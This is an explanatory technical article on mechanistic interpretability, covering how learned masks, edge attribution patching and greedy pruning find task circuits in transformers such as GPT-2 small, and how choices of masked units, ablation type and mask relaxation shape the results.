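# Finding Circuits in Neural Networks with Learned Masks

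## What it means to search a network for the part that does a task

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a trained neural network that carries out a particular task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Most of the work is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model does many tasks with the same set of weights. To study one task separately from the rest, researchers switch off parts of the network and check whether it still does that task.

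Researchers found the first circuits by hand, and learned masks automate the search. Each part of the network gets a switch with a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). The network's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, adjusts the switches until a small set of parts can do the task without the others.

### The network as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors using two types of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model on which most circuit discovery methods have been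 tested, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

These components combine by addition, which is what makes it possible to draw the network as a graph. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. The heads within a layer work in parallel and each adds its own output, so the sum splits further, down to single heads. Write $y_0$ for the embedding, $y_j$ for the output of component $j$, and $f_i$ for the computation inside component $i$. Then

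$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} y_j\Big).$$

Each term in that sum is one component's contribution to another, and an experimenter can change it for one recipient without changing it for the others. So each component becomes a node, and each contribution becomes an edge $j \to i$. Edges can skip layers, so a head in the first layer has a direct edge to an MLP in the last. In the standard version of the graph, described in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a head receives edges from everything in earlier layers, an MLP receives those plus edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output node receives an edge from every component. For GPT-2 small, this graph has about 32,000 edges.

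### A task, a corrupted prompt and a circuit

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. In the prompt "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana", who receives the mango. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because it uses real language but can be solved by a short procedure: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, although the right name's probability averaged only 49%.

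Wang and colleagues traced influence backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of the classes correspond roughly to the three steps of the recipe. On the mango prompt, one group of heads detects that "Kristi" has occurred before, another keeps the final group from attending to that name, and the final group copies the remaining name, "Juana", to the output. Automated methods aim only to find the subgraph, and a person still has to work out what each piece does.

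To run such a search, researchers need a dataset of prompts on which the model's predictions show a clear pattern. Most methods also need a corrupted version of each prompt, with a small change that alters the answer. For the mango prompt, this could be the same sentence with names from another example: "Maria and Daniel found a mango. Daniel gave it to". This changes only the information about who did what, and keeps the grammar and the mango the same.

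Removing part of a network, called ablation, means replacing its output with zero, an average, or the value the same component produces on the corrupted prompt. In the last case, the experimenter runs the model on both prompts and, at every removed edge, gives the receiving component the sender's output from the Maria-and-Daniel sentence. Information about Juana and Kristi can then reach the model's output only through the remaining edges.

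A circuit, then, is a subgraph that someone claims carries out the task inside the full model. The claim is testable: ablate everything outside the subgraph, run the prompts, and compare the outputs with those of the intact model. How closely they match is the circuit's faithfulness. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

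$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathcal G}\,\|\,p_{\mathcal C}) = \sum_{y} p_{\mathcal G}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\mathcal G}(y)}{p_{\mathcal C}(y)},$$

where $p_{\mathcal G}$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $p_{\mathcal C}$ is the circuit's. It is zero when the two are identical. For a sense of scale, suppose the full model were certain of "Juana" and the circuit split its probability evenly between "Juana" and "Kristi". The divergence would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Note that the comparison is with the model and not with the right answer. Where the model gets a prompt wrong, a faithful circuit gets it wrong in the same way.

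### The search problem

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the search as a constrained optimisation:

$$\arg\min_{\mathcal C}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\Big[D\big(p_{\mathcal G}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal C}(y\mid x,\tilde x)\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|\mathcal C|}{|\mathcal G|}\ \ge\ c.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\tilde x$ its corrupted partner, $D$ a measure of discrepancy such as the KL divergence, and $|\mathcal C|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ the numbers of edges in the circuit and in the full graph. The constraint sets a minimum sparsity $c$, the share of edges that must go. Without it the problem has a useless answer, since the full model matches itself perfectly. (The notation also suggests that there is one best circuit to find, which Chen and colleagues dispute.)

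Trying every subgraph is infeasible. Each edge is either in or out, so a graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ subgraphs. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,000 edges, this number has more than 9,600 digits.

Edges interact, so testing each one alone and keeping those that matter most can miss parts of a circuit. The IOI circuit, for example, contains what Wang and colleagues call backup heads, which do little in the intact model but start copying the name when the experimenter knocks out the heads that normally do so. A simpler example is the toy network that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$ from their outputs $x$ and $y$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is a logical OR, since the result is 1 if either head is on. Setting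 either head's output to zero leaves the result at 1, so both heads look dispensable when tested one at a time, even though setting both to zero drops the result to 0.

### Three ways to search

**Greedy removal.** Conmy and colleagues proposed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts from the full graph and works back from the output node. At each node, it ablates the incoming edges one by one and measures the KL divergence again after each ablation. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps it. A higher $\tau$ gives a sparser circuit. ACDC partly accounts for interactions, because it tests each edge with all earlier removals in place. But it never revisits a decision, so the order of testing can affect the result, as it did in one of the paper's tasks. On the OR network, ACDC drops the first head it tests,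 since this doesn't raise the divergence, and then has to keep the second. The method is also slow because it needs a new run of the model for every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues consider this prohibitive for a model such as CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges.

**One-shot gradient scores.** Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces all those separate runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, pick a task metric $L$, for instance the gap between the model's raw scores for "Juana" and "Kristi", and give each edge the score

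$$\left|\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}\right|,$$

where $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the signals on that edge for the original and the corrupted prompt. In words: how far the signal would move, times how steeply the metric responds to a small movement in that direction. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the scores for every edge at once, and the circuit is the $k$ edges with the highest scores. EAP uses gradients, but it trains nothing. It takes a single reading at a single point, the intact model, and no edge's score reflects what happens when other edges go.

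The estimate is also rough. On a code-completion task in a small model, Syed and colleagues compared the estimated effects with the measured ones and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). For the outliers they examined, the metric curves as the signal moves from clean to corrupted, so a straight-line estimate from the starting point overshoots. The scores still did well at picking out the edges of circuits that people had found by hand, which surprised the researchers. KL divergence cannot serve as the metric, because at the intact model it is zero, its minimum, and so every gradient is zero too. Similarly, in the OR network, the gate is flat when both heads are on, so both heads get a score of zero. Conmy and colleagues tested a related gradient score for whole components, and it missed both heads.

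**Learned masks.** The third approach attaches a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 to each edge. The receiving component gets the blend $z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j$, where $\tilde y_j$ is the sending component's output on the corrupted prompt. The edge is intact at 1 and fully ablated at 0. The blend varies smoothly in between, so gradient descent can learn the mask values. Training adjusts them all together to reduce both the divergence from the full model and the number of open edges. At the end, a cut-off converts each value to 0 or 1.

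EAP and learned masks are closely related. The derivative of the metric with respect to $z_{ji}$, evaluated where every mask value is 1, is EAP's score with the sign reversed (before taking the absolute value). EAP in effect computes this gradient once, while mask training takes a step, recomputes the gradient in the partly ablated network, and repeats. Each edge's gradient in mask training therefore depends on the current state of all the others, so a backup head that looked idle in the intact model can begin to matter once the mask has weakened the heads it stands in for. This is the main argument for learned masks, and Chen and colleagues, surveying the methods, say that optimising the edges jointly does tend to beat the heuristic searches. But learning a mask requires a training run, which has settings to choose and can go wrong.

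Joint training still does not recover both heads of the OR network, though. When Conmy and colleagues ran a learned mask on it, the mask kept only one of the two heads, along with several nodes that did not belong. The extra nodes are a failure of the method, but the missing head is arguably a result of how the search problem is defined. One head is enough to reproduce the output, and a sparsity constraint rewards dropping the other, so a better optimiser would only drop it more reliably.

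### Where learned masks came from

Masks of this type are older than circuit discovery. Engineers have pruned neural networks since at least 1989, mostly to make them smaller and faster. Some hoped that pruned networks would also be easier to understand, but Conmy and colleagues think progress toward that goal has been limited.

The technique behind most of the later work comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. They gave each weight, or group of weights, a random gate that can be exactly zero, and penalised the expected number of non-zero gates (the "L0 norm" of the title is the count of non-zero entries). They wanted to compress networks and improve generalisation, and they trained the gates and weights together. This produces a new, smaller network, so the method reveals little about how any existing network works.

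Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put the gates on whole attention heads and used them for interpretation, to find out which heads a translation model needs. In the English–Russian model, they could remove 38 of the encoder's 48 heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. Heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, were the last to be removed. However, they fine-tuned the encoder's weights along with the gates. They held only the decoder fixed, so that it could not take over the functions of pruned heads. The ten remaining heads may therefore have taken on functions that other heads performed in the original model.

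*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced the step of freezing the weights, in a method called subnetwork probing. The method addressed a concern about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether it encodes, say, parts of speech. A probe with enough capacity can learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is no evidence about the model. Cao and colleagues instead searched for a subnetwork inside the language model BERT that already did the task. They trained a mask that set some of BERT's weights to zero, plus a classification layer on top, and kept the remaining weights unchanged. They reasoned that a mask has less capacity to learn the task itself because it can only remove weights.

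Subnetwork probing was first used for circuit discovery as a baseline for ACDC. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classification layer, replaced the training loss with the KL divergence from the full model, and let the mask blend between clean and corrupted outputs, where the original method had scaled weights towards zero. They masked nodes and counted every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the circuit. This version performed worse than ACDC overall. In the paper's appendices, they mention an edge-based version of subnetwork probing as a possible way to reduce the computation the search needs. Bhaskar and colleagues built such a method the following year. It has a mask value for every edge, so a head can keep its connection to one later component and lose its connection to another.

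## Choosing the parts to mask and what replaces a removed part

Before training a mask, a researcher has to choose which parts of the network get a switch and what the other parts receive when a switch is off. These choices largely determine what the resulting circuit means, and different choices can produce quite different subgraphs for the same model and task.

### Which parts get a switch

The coarsest common choice is one mask for each attention head and each MLP. Finer units need more masks. For GPT-2 small the numbers are:

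| Unit | Masks needed | What one mask removes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 156 | A component's whole output |
| Edges | 32,491 | One component's contribution to one input of another |
| Neurons and channels | 55,296 | A single number inside a component |
| Weights | About 85 million | One entry of a weight matrix |
| Sparse-autoencoder latents | 294,912, with 24,576 per layer | One learned direction in a vector |

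Searching over only 156 masks takes little compute, and it produces a list of components that a person can study one at a time. But the list doesn't show which connections between components the task uses, because a kept head stays connected to every other kept component. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that a head mask can remove an edge only by removing a component at one end of it. A head also often has several unrelated functions, and a head mask can only keep or remove them all together.

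Edge masks show how the components of a circuit are connected. On the mango prompt, they can show that the heads that copy "Juana" depend on heads that detect the repeated "Kristi", and which path connects them. But an edge carries the sender's whole output vector, so the mask doesn't show which part of that vector the receiver needs.

Masks can be placed inside a component, on an MLP's neurons or a head's channels. An MLP in GPT-2 small expands its 768 input numbers into 3,072 hidden neurons, then compresses these into 768 output numbers. Each head works with 64 numbers, called its channels. Masks at this level can show that a task uses only part of an MLP. Masking the edges between neurons is much harder because there are so many. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, count 2.3 million neuron-to-neuron connections between two successive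 MLP layers of GPT-2.

Masks on individual weights, which Cao and colleagues used in subnetwork probing, are finer still. They help show where a model stores what it needs for a task. They are poor at simplifying the graph because, as Yu and colleagues explain, a component stays connected to all its neighbours until the mask has removed every one of its weights. Their method, DiscoGP, trains masks on weights and edges together. In the circuits it found, the surviving attention weights were mostly in the lower layers and the surviving edges mostly in the upper ones, a difference that neither kind of mask could have shown alone. Even so, when Haider and colleagues examined a DiscoGP circuit for the IOI task, all 36,864 hidden MLP neurons were still active.

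The last row of the table comes from separate work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite one of the model's internal vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. The weight on each direction is called a latent. Many latents respond to something a person can name, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bhaskar and colleagues cite Marks and colleagues (2024), who find circuits made of latents. The number of masks depends on the size of the dictionary, and the figure in the table assumes one dictionary per layer with 32 directions for each number in the vector. The main drawback is that the autoencoder only approximates the original vector. A circuit of latents therefore describes the model combined with this approximation, and the researcher has to decide whether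 to keep or remove the part of the vector that the latents miss.

### Counting the edges

The figure of 32,491 depends on how the graph represents an attention head. A head selects which earlier positions to attend to by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at the others, then moves information from those positions in the form of value vectors. Conmy and colleagues gave the queries, keys and values separate incoming edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues and Yu and colleagues later did the same. With separate edges, a mask can show that a head uses an earlier component's output to determine where it attends but does not copy that output.

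So each head has three inputs, and a layer of 12 heads has 36. Number the layers from 0 to 11. The heads in layer $\ell$ can receive from the embedding and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) of each earlier layer, which makes $1 + 13\ell$ senders. Summing over the layers gives the edges into heads:

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} 36\,(1+13\ell) \;=\; 36\,(12 + 13\cdot 66) \;=\; 31{,}320.$$

An MLP has a single input, but it also receives from the 12 heads in its own layer:

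$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} (1+13\ell+12) \;=\; 156 + 858 \;=\; 1{,}014.$$

The output node receives from the embedding and all 156 components, which adds 157 edges. The total is $31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491$. (A count that included the links inside each head, from query, key and value to the head's output, would be 432 higher.)

About 96% of these edges lead into attention heads, so a circuit's edge sparsity mostly measures what fraction of those edges the search has removed. At 97% sparsity, a person still has about 975 edges to interpret.

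The number of edges also grows roughly with the square of the number of components. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers, each with 40 heads and an MLP, for a total of 1,640 components. That is about ten times as many components as GPT-2 small, but it has about 120 times as many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues report 3,872,820 edges for CodeLlama-13B, which matches the same counting rules if one leaves out the edges from the embedding.

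### The cost of masking edges

An ordinary transformer has no place to apply an edge mask. Its residual stream holds only the running total, so once a head has added its output, the network can't remove that output for one recipient and keep it for the others. A mask on a whole component avoids this problem because it changes the output before the addition, and every recipient gets the same altered value.

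Bhaskar and colleagues therefore rebuild the network around a disentangled residual stream, an earlier design by Friedman and colleagues. The rebuilt network stores every component's output separately and computes a new weighted sum of these outputs at each input, using that input's own set of masks. GPT-2 small has 445 inputs: 432 for the heads, 12 for the MLPs and one for the final output. The unmodified model computes only 25 different sums, because all the heads in a layer read the same one.

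All this takes memory because training reuses the stored outputs to compute gradients. Haider and colleagues measured 33,354 MB for Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, on GPT-2 small with 32 prompts at a time. Running it on CodeLlama-13B took 32 H100 GPUs. It is unclear whether EAP needs more memory or less. Haider and colleagues report a higher figure for it, about 73 GB, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues expect it to need less than Edge Pruning. The measurements probably depend as much on the implementation as on the method.

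One way to reduce the work is to train masks on fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP first and then pruning only the edges it keeps. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses this approach and reports a 46% speed-up over baseline algorithms with no loss of faithfulness.

Edge masks caused a second problem, this time in training. When Bhaskar and colleagues used edge masks alone, runs tended to stall at low sparsity, with too many edges still open. They fixed this by adding a mask $z_j$ for each component and multiplying it into all the edges that leave that component:

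$$\tilde z_{ji} \;=\; z_{ji}\, z_j .$$

An edge now stays open only if its own mask and its sender's node mask are both open, so adding node masks can only remove more edges.

To see why this helps, consider a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small. It has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the inputs of later heads, 12 to MLPs and one to the output. If the task doesn't need the head, edge masks alone have to move 409 separate numbers to zero, and each of them may have only a slight effect on the loss. The node mask can close them all at once. Its gradient is

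$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_j} \;=\; \sum_i z_{ji}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \tilde z_{ji}},$$

so it adds up the evidence from all the outgoing edges, including evidence too weak to move any single edge mask very far. Bhaskar and colleagues don't give this derivation, but it fits their explanation that the second set of masks lets training discard unimportant components quickly.

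### Masking at several levels at once

Multi-granular node pruning, which Haider and colleagues proposed in December 2025, masks components and the parts inside them, but not the edges between components. In GPT-2 small, it puts masks on attention blocks (all 12 heads of a layer together), MLP blocks, single heads, the channels inside heads, and the hidden and output neurons of MLPs. One training run adjusts the masks' 55,465 trainable numbers together. Afterwards, the method enforces a hierarchy, so if the mask on an MLP block is off, every neuron inside the block is turned off too.

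During training, the network processes two streams. The first runs the corrupted prompt through the unmodified model. The second starts from the original prompt, and at each masked unit it blends in the corrupted stream's value, with the mask setting the proportion. Because the masks apply to nodes, the blended output can go directly into an ordinary residual stream. The method keeps an unmasked copy of the model in memory for comparison, but with batches of 32 prompts it still needs only 6,270 MB, less than a fifth of what the same researchers measured for Edge Pruning.

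In the paper's first version, the IOI circuit kept 21 of the 144 heads, while Edge Pruning's kept 41. The 21-head circuit favoured the right name about as strongly as the full model did, with a gap of 3.20 between the two names' raw scores, compared with 3.18 in the model. But other parts of the distribution had shifted, and the circuit's KL divergence from the model was 0.60, compared with 0.36 for Edge Pruning. The first version reported a lower divergence than Edge Pruning's on the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43. In a later revision, Edge Pruning has the lower divergence on all three tasks.

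The circuits also changed between the versions. In the first version, the IOI circuit kept all 12 MLPs and had attention heads in only four layers, and Haider and colleagues concluded that every MLP is essential for the task. In the revision, after they replaced six sparsity settings with a single one, the circuit kept 6 MLPs and 34 heads spread over six layers, with nearly the same divergence. The claim about the MLPs was therefore too strong. The claim that whole components are often larger than a task requires is better supported. In the six MLPs that the revised circuit keeps, the masks removed almost half of the hidden neurons. The Edge Pruning circuit that the paper uses for comparison keeps all 12 MLPs intact.

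Without edge masks, the circuit doesn't show which surviving parts exchange information, which is the main limitation listed in the paper. The circuit also looks dense when measured by edges, since every edge between two surviving parts stays. Haider and colleagues tried pruning edges afterwards, on the much smaller graph that remained. For IOI, this raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1%, but it used 1.3 GB of extra memory and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%. Doing the two steps in this order seems promising for larger models, where storing every component's output is hardest. The node masks alone already run on Llama 3.1-8B, where they removed 95.7% of the heads on a task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

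Haider and colleagues removed neurons by giving them the values they take on the corrupted prompt. They describe the removed neurons as irrelevant, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a neuron that is necessary but takes the same value on both prompts would also look dispensable. Whether such a neuron belongs in the circuit depends on what counts as removal.

### Four things to put in place of a removed part

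In general, a mask blends the sender's output $y_j$ with a replacement $r_j$, giving $z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,r_j$. The replacement doesn't have to be the output on the corrupted prompt, and researchers have used four main options.

| Ablation | Replacement $r_j$ | Question it asks of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Can the kept parts do the task if nothing else contributes anything? |
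| Mean | The part's average output over a set of prompts | Can they do it if the other parts contribute only what is typical for those prompts? |
| Interchange | The part's output on another prompt, usually a corrupted partner | Can they do it if the other parts run on that other prompt? |
| Optimal | A constant vector trained to minimise the loss | How well can they do if the other parts carry no information about the prompt but cause as little disruption as possible? |

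A toy example shows how far the four can differ. Suppose one head outputs 6 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 4 when it is the second. A later component subtracts 5, which normally gives $+1$ or $-1$, and uses the sign of the result.

With zero ablation, the later component receives $-5$, which points to the second name five times as strongly as any real prompt does. With mean ablation, it receives 0 if both answers are equally common. This value favours neither name, but the component never receives it in normal use. Interchange ablation gives $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the answer's position in the other prompt. The head seems unnecessary if that position matches the original, but otherwise the later component receives a clear signal for the wrong name. Optimal ablation uses training to find the constant that does the least damage. Here that constant is probably close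 to 5, but training would move it elsewhere if the later component worked badly with an input of 0.

The difference between zero and interchange ablation also shows up in the algebra. Write $\tilde h_i = \sum_j \tilde y_j$ for the total that component $i$ receives when the whole model runs on the corrupted prompt. Under interchange ablation, its input in the masked network is

$$\sum_j \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big) \;=\; \tilde h_i + \sum_j z_{ji}\,(y_j - \tilde y_j).$$

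Each component's input starts at its value in the corrupted run, and each kept edge adds only the difference between its value in the masked network and its value in that run. If both prompts are English sentences that end where a name should come next, the circuit doesn't have to include the parts that detect this. With every edge removed, the model still gives a sensible continuation of the corrupted prompt. Under zero ablation, the input is just $\sum_j z_{ji}\,y_j$, so the circuit has to include every part the task needs, including those that handle grammar.

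### Separating lost information from added noise

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They observe that replacing a part's output can harm the model in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt that later components need, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. In spoofing, the replacement makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it conflicts with the signals from intact parts and produces a combination that never occurred in training. A measure of a part's importance should count only the harm from deletion.

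Spoofing can't be removed completely, because any value might convey something to later layers. It can be minimised. Li and Janson replace the part's output with the constant

$$a^* \;=\; \arg\min_a\ g(a), \qquad g(a) \;=\; \mathbb E_x\big[\,D\big(p_{\mathcal G}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{a}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $p_a$ is the model's output distribution when the constant $a$ stands in for the part, and $D$ is again a discrepancy such as the KL divergence. A constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one.

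They prove that no other replacement independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss. Suppose the replacement $R$ is random but independent of the prompt, such as the part's output on a randomly drawn sentence. The expected loss is then the average of $g(R)$ over the possible values of $R$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum $g(a^*)$. The result also covers zero and the mean, which are constants. Since $a^*$ deletes just as much information, any extra loss from these methods must come from spoofing.

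By this measure, most of the damage from the older methods is spoofing. Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that with a randomly drawn prompt, and 33% of that under mean ablation. Interchange ablation with a matched partner came much closer to optimal ablation, whose loss was 89% as large. The partner shares most of its words with the original prompt, so the replacement values rarely conflict with the rest of the network.

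Because of that sharing, the theorem doesn't cover matched partners. A replacement computed from a matched partner depends on the original prompt and could pass on useful information about it, so it could in principle give a lower loss than any constant. In whole IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, however, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than interchange ablation, even though optimal ablation removes at least as much information. Li and Janson infer that matched partners also cause some spoofing when a search ablates thousands of edges at once.

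Learned masks suit this ablation well because gradient descent can train the constants and the masks in the same run. The best constants depend on which other parts are missing, so ACDC would have to refit them for every candidate circuit it tests, and EAP would need them before it had chosen a circuit. Li and Janson use one constant per component, so all the ablated edges leaving a component carry the same value. They start each constant at the component's mean output.

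As further evidence for optimal ablation, Li and Janson compare learned circuits with handmade ones. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below that of the handmade circuit. Under the other three ablations, learned circuits with fewer edges than the handmade one had losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson think the handmade circuit is probably close to right, because researchers chose its parts after studying the mechanism in detail, so they trust the ablation under which it compares best with learned circuits. This is reasonable but a little circular, because automated searches are partly meant to check handmade circuits. Optimal ablation also adds parameters to the original model, since its constants are trained on the task.

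### Whether a circuit should work on its own

Yu and colleagues argue that a circuit should be able to do the task in isolation, with everything outside it set to zero. They prefer zero because it leaves nothing behind. Values from another prompt, they argue, "retain vestiges of information about the original input", so a circuit found this way may depend on parts that are supposedly gone. In their tests, circuits from earlier methods fell to near-random performance when everything outside them was set to zero. When they removed those circuits instead, the rest of the model could still do the task reasonably well, which suggests that the circuits had missed something.

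The mango prompt and its Maria-and-Daniel partner confirm the concern about leftover information. The names are different, but the answer in both sentences is the first name, so a removed head that signals "the answer is the first name" still gives the correct signal when it runs on the partner. The circuit only has to look up the first name, and it can omit the parts that worked out which position to use. Something similar could happen in Edge Pruning's IOI experiments, where Bhaskar and colleagues make the corrupted prompt by putting different names into the same template.

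A better-chosen partner prompt prevents this leak. Wang and colleagues used three different random names, as in "Maria and Daniel found a mango. Peter gave it to". The values that replace the removed parts then don't signal a repeated name, so the circuit has to include the heads that detect repetition. But someone has to find a suitable partner for each task. Li and Janson note that the choice is subjective and that a good partner may not exist for some tasks, partly because the two prompts should match token by token except at the words that matter.

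The usual objection to zeros is that they push the network outside its normal range. Components of a trained network often have outputs whose average is far from zero, and later layers have adapted to that average, so removing it can break computations unrelated to the task. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore chose interchange ablation, which keeps the sums that each component receives close to ones that occur on real prompts. Li and Janson's measurements support the objection. For the median component, zeroing does about nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant. That constant also removes all information about the prompt, which weakens the argument that only zeros are strict enough.

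Yu and colleagues reject this objection to zero ablation. Wang and colleagues had found that zero ablation gave noisy results, which Yu and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the circuits and the search method. They also show that a mask trained with zeros from the start can find subgraphs that work almost perfectly alone. This establishes that such subgraphs exist, but it is weaker evidence about how the intact model does the task, because the kept components get inputs they never get in the intact model. There are also grounds to suspect that the model doesn't use some of the small circuits found with zeros. The failure of earlier circuits in isolation is also weaker evidence against them than it may seem. Those searches looked for the parts that must run on the original prompt while everything else runs on a similar one, and that goal doesn't require the parts to work when the rest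 of the network is set to zero.

Some researchers now use separate words for the two kinds of result. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the DiscoGP work, uses "sheaf" for a self-contained subgraph, defined by a choice of weights as well as edges. Chen and colleagues use the term more loosely. They mask only edges and, unless they state otherwise, set removed edges to zero for both circuits and sheaves. The important difference is whether the subgraph has to work when everything outside it is zero. An IOI sheaf must contain everything needed to produce a name from the sentence alone, whereas an IOI circuit found by interchange ablation can leave out anything the corrupted prompt already supplies. So a difference in their edge counts doesn't show that one search worked better, and the ranking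 of two circuits can reverse when the ablation used to score them changes.

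## Making an on/off choice trainable by gradient descent

Once a researcher has chosen which parts to mask and what replaces them, training has to set each mask to 0 or 1. Gradient descent can't do this directly because it lowers the loss by changing values in small steps, and a value that must be 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. Mask-learning methods therefore use a relaxation, a continuous stand-in for the 0/1 choice. Researchers have tried several relaxations, which differ in how well their gradients reflect the effect of removing an edge.

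### Why a hard switch has no useful gradient

Each mask value $z$ comes from a mask logit $\phi$, which can be any number. The simplest rule is a step function, $z = H(\phi)$, which is 1 if $\phi$ is positive and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the gradient for the logit is

$$\frac{dL}{d\phi} \;=\; \frac{dL}{dz}\cdot\frac{dz}{d\phi},$$

where $L$ is the loss. The factor $dL/dz$ is useful, since it measures how the loss responds when the receiving component gets slightly more or less of the original signal. But $dz/d\phi$ is zero wherever the step function is flat. That is everywhere except $\phi = 0$, where the function jumps and has no derivative. The product is zero, so no logit ever moves.

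A sigmoid, $z = \sigma(\phi) = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, removes the jump. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its slope, $z(1-z)$, is never exactly zero. Gradient descent can train sigmoid masks, but they tend to settle at intermediate values.

For example, suppose an edge leads to a component that responds only when its input passes a threshold. The task loss $L(z)$ is 1 for mask values up to 0.4, falls linearly to 0 at $z = 0.6$, and stays at 0 above that. A sparsity penalty adds $0.5z$. The total loss is 0.5 with the edge kept ($z = 1$) and 1 with it removed ($z = 0$), so the circuit should include the edge. But the total is only 0.3 at $z = 0.6$. If the mask value starts near 1, gradient descent lowers it to 0.6, because this reduces the penalty without affecting the task loss, and it stops there.

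Li and Janson give this as their reason for not training mask values directly. Each mask tends to converge to the best strength for its signal, but the aim is to decide whether to keep the signal. In the example, rounding 0.6 up to 1 happens to give the right answer. With a lower threshold, the mask could settle at 0.3, and rounding it down to 0 would remove an edge that the task needs.

### Training the probability of keeping an edge

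One way to avoid intermediate solutions is to make the mask random. Give each edge a probability $\theta = \sigma(\phi)$ of being present, run the network on randomly drawn circuits, and minimise the average loss. For a single edge with penalty $\lambda$, this average is

$$\theta\,L(1) + (1-\theta)\,L(0) + \lambda\theta .$$

In the example, the average is $1 - 0.5\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. Because the average is linear in $\theta$, no intermediate probability can give a lower average than both endpoints. With many edges, the average is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so some best solution has every probability equal to 0 or 1, which is an ordinary circuit.

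For edge $k$, the slope of the average task loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_k}\,\mathbb E[L] \;=\; \mathbb E\big[L(z_k = 1) - L(z_k = 0)\big],$$

where the expectation covers random draws of the prompts and of all the other edges. This is the quantity a circuit search needs: the effect of removing the edge completely, averaged over the circuits under consideration. The averaging also helps with the OR network, where removing either head alone does nothing. If each head is present in half of the runs, removing the first one changes the result whenever the second is absent. Both heads then get a non-zero gradient, whereas their EAP scores are zero.

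Computing the slope exactly takes two runs per edge for every circuit drawn, which is far too many. An estimate that needs fewer runs uses only the losses, crediting an edge if runs that included it had lower losses than runs that didn't. Li and Janson found these estimates poor, because most of the variation in the loss comes from which of the thousands of other edges happened to be present. Louizos and colleagues raised the same objection to REINFORCE, the standard method of this type. The usual corrections need an auxiliary model or extra runs of the network.

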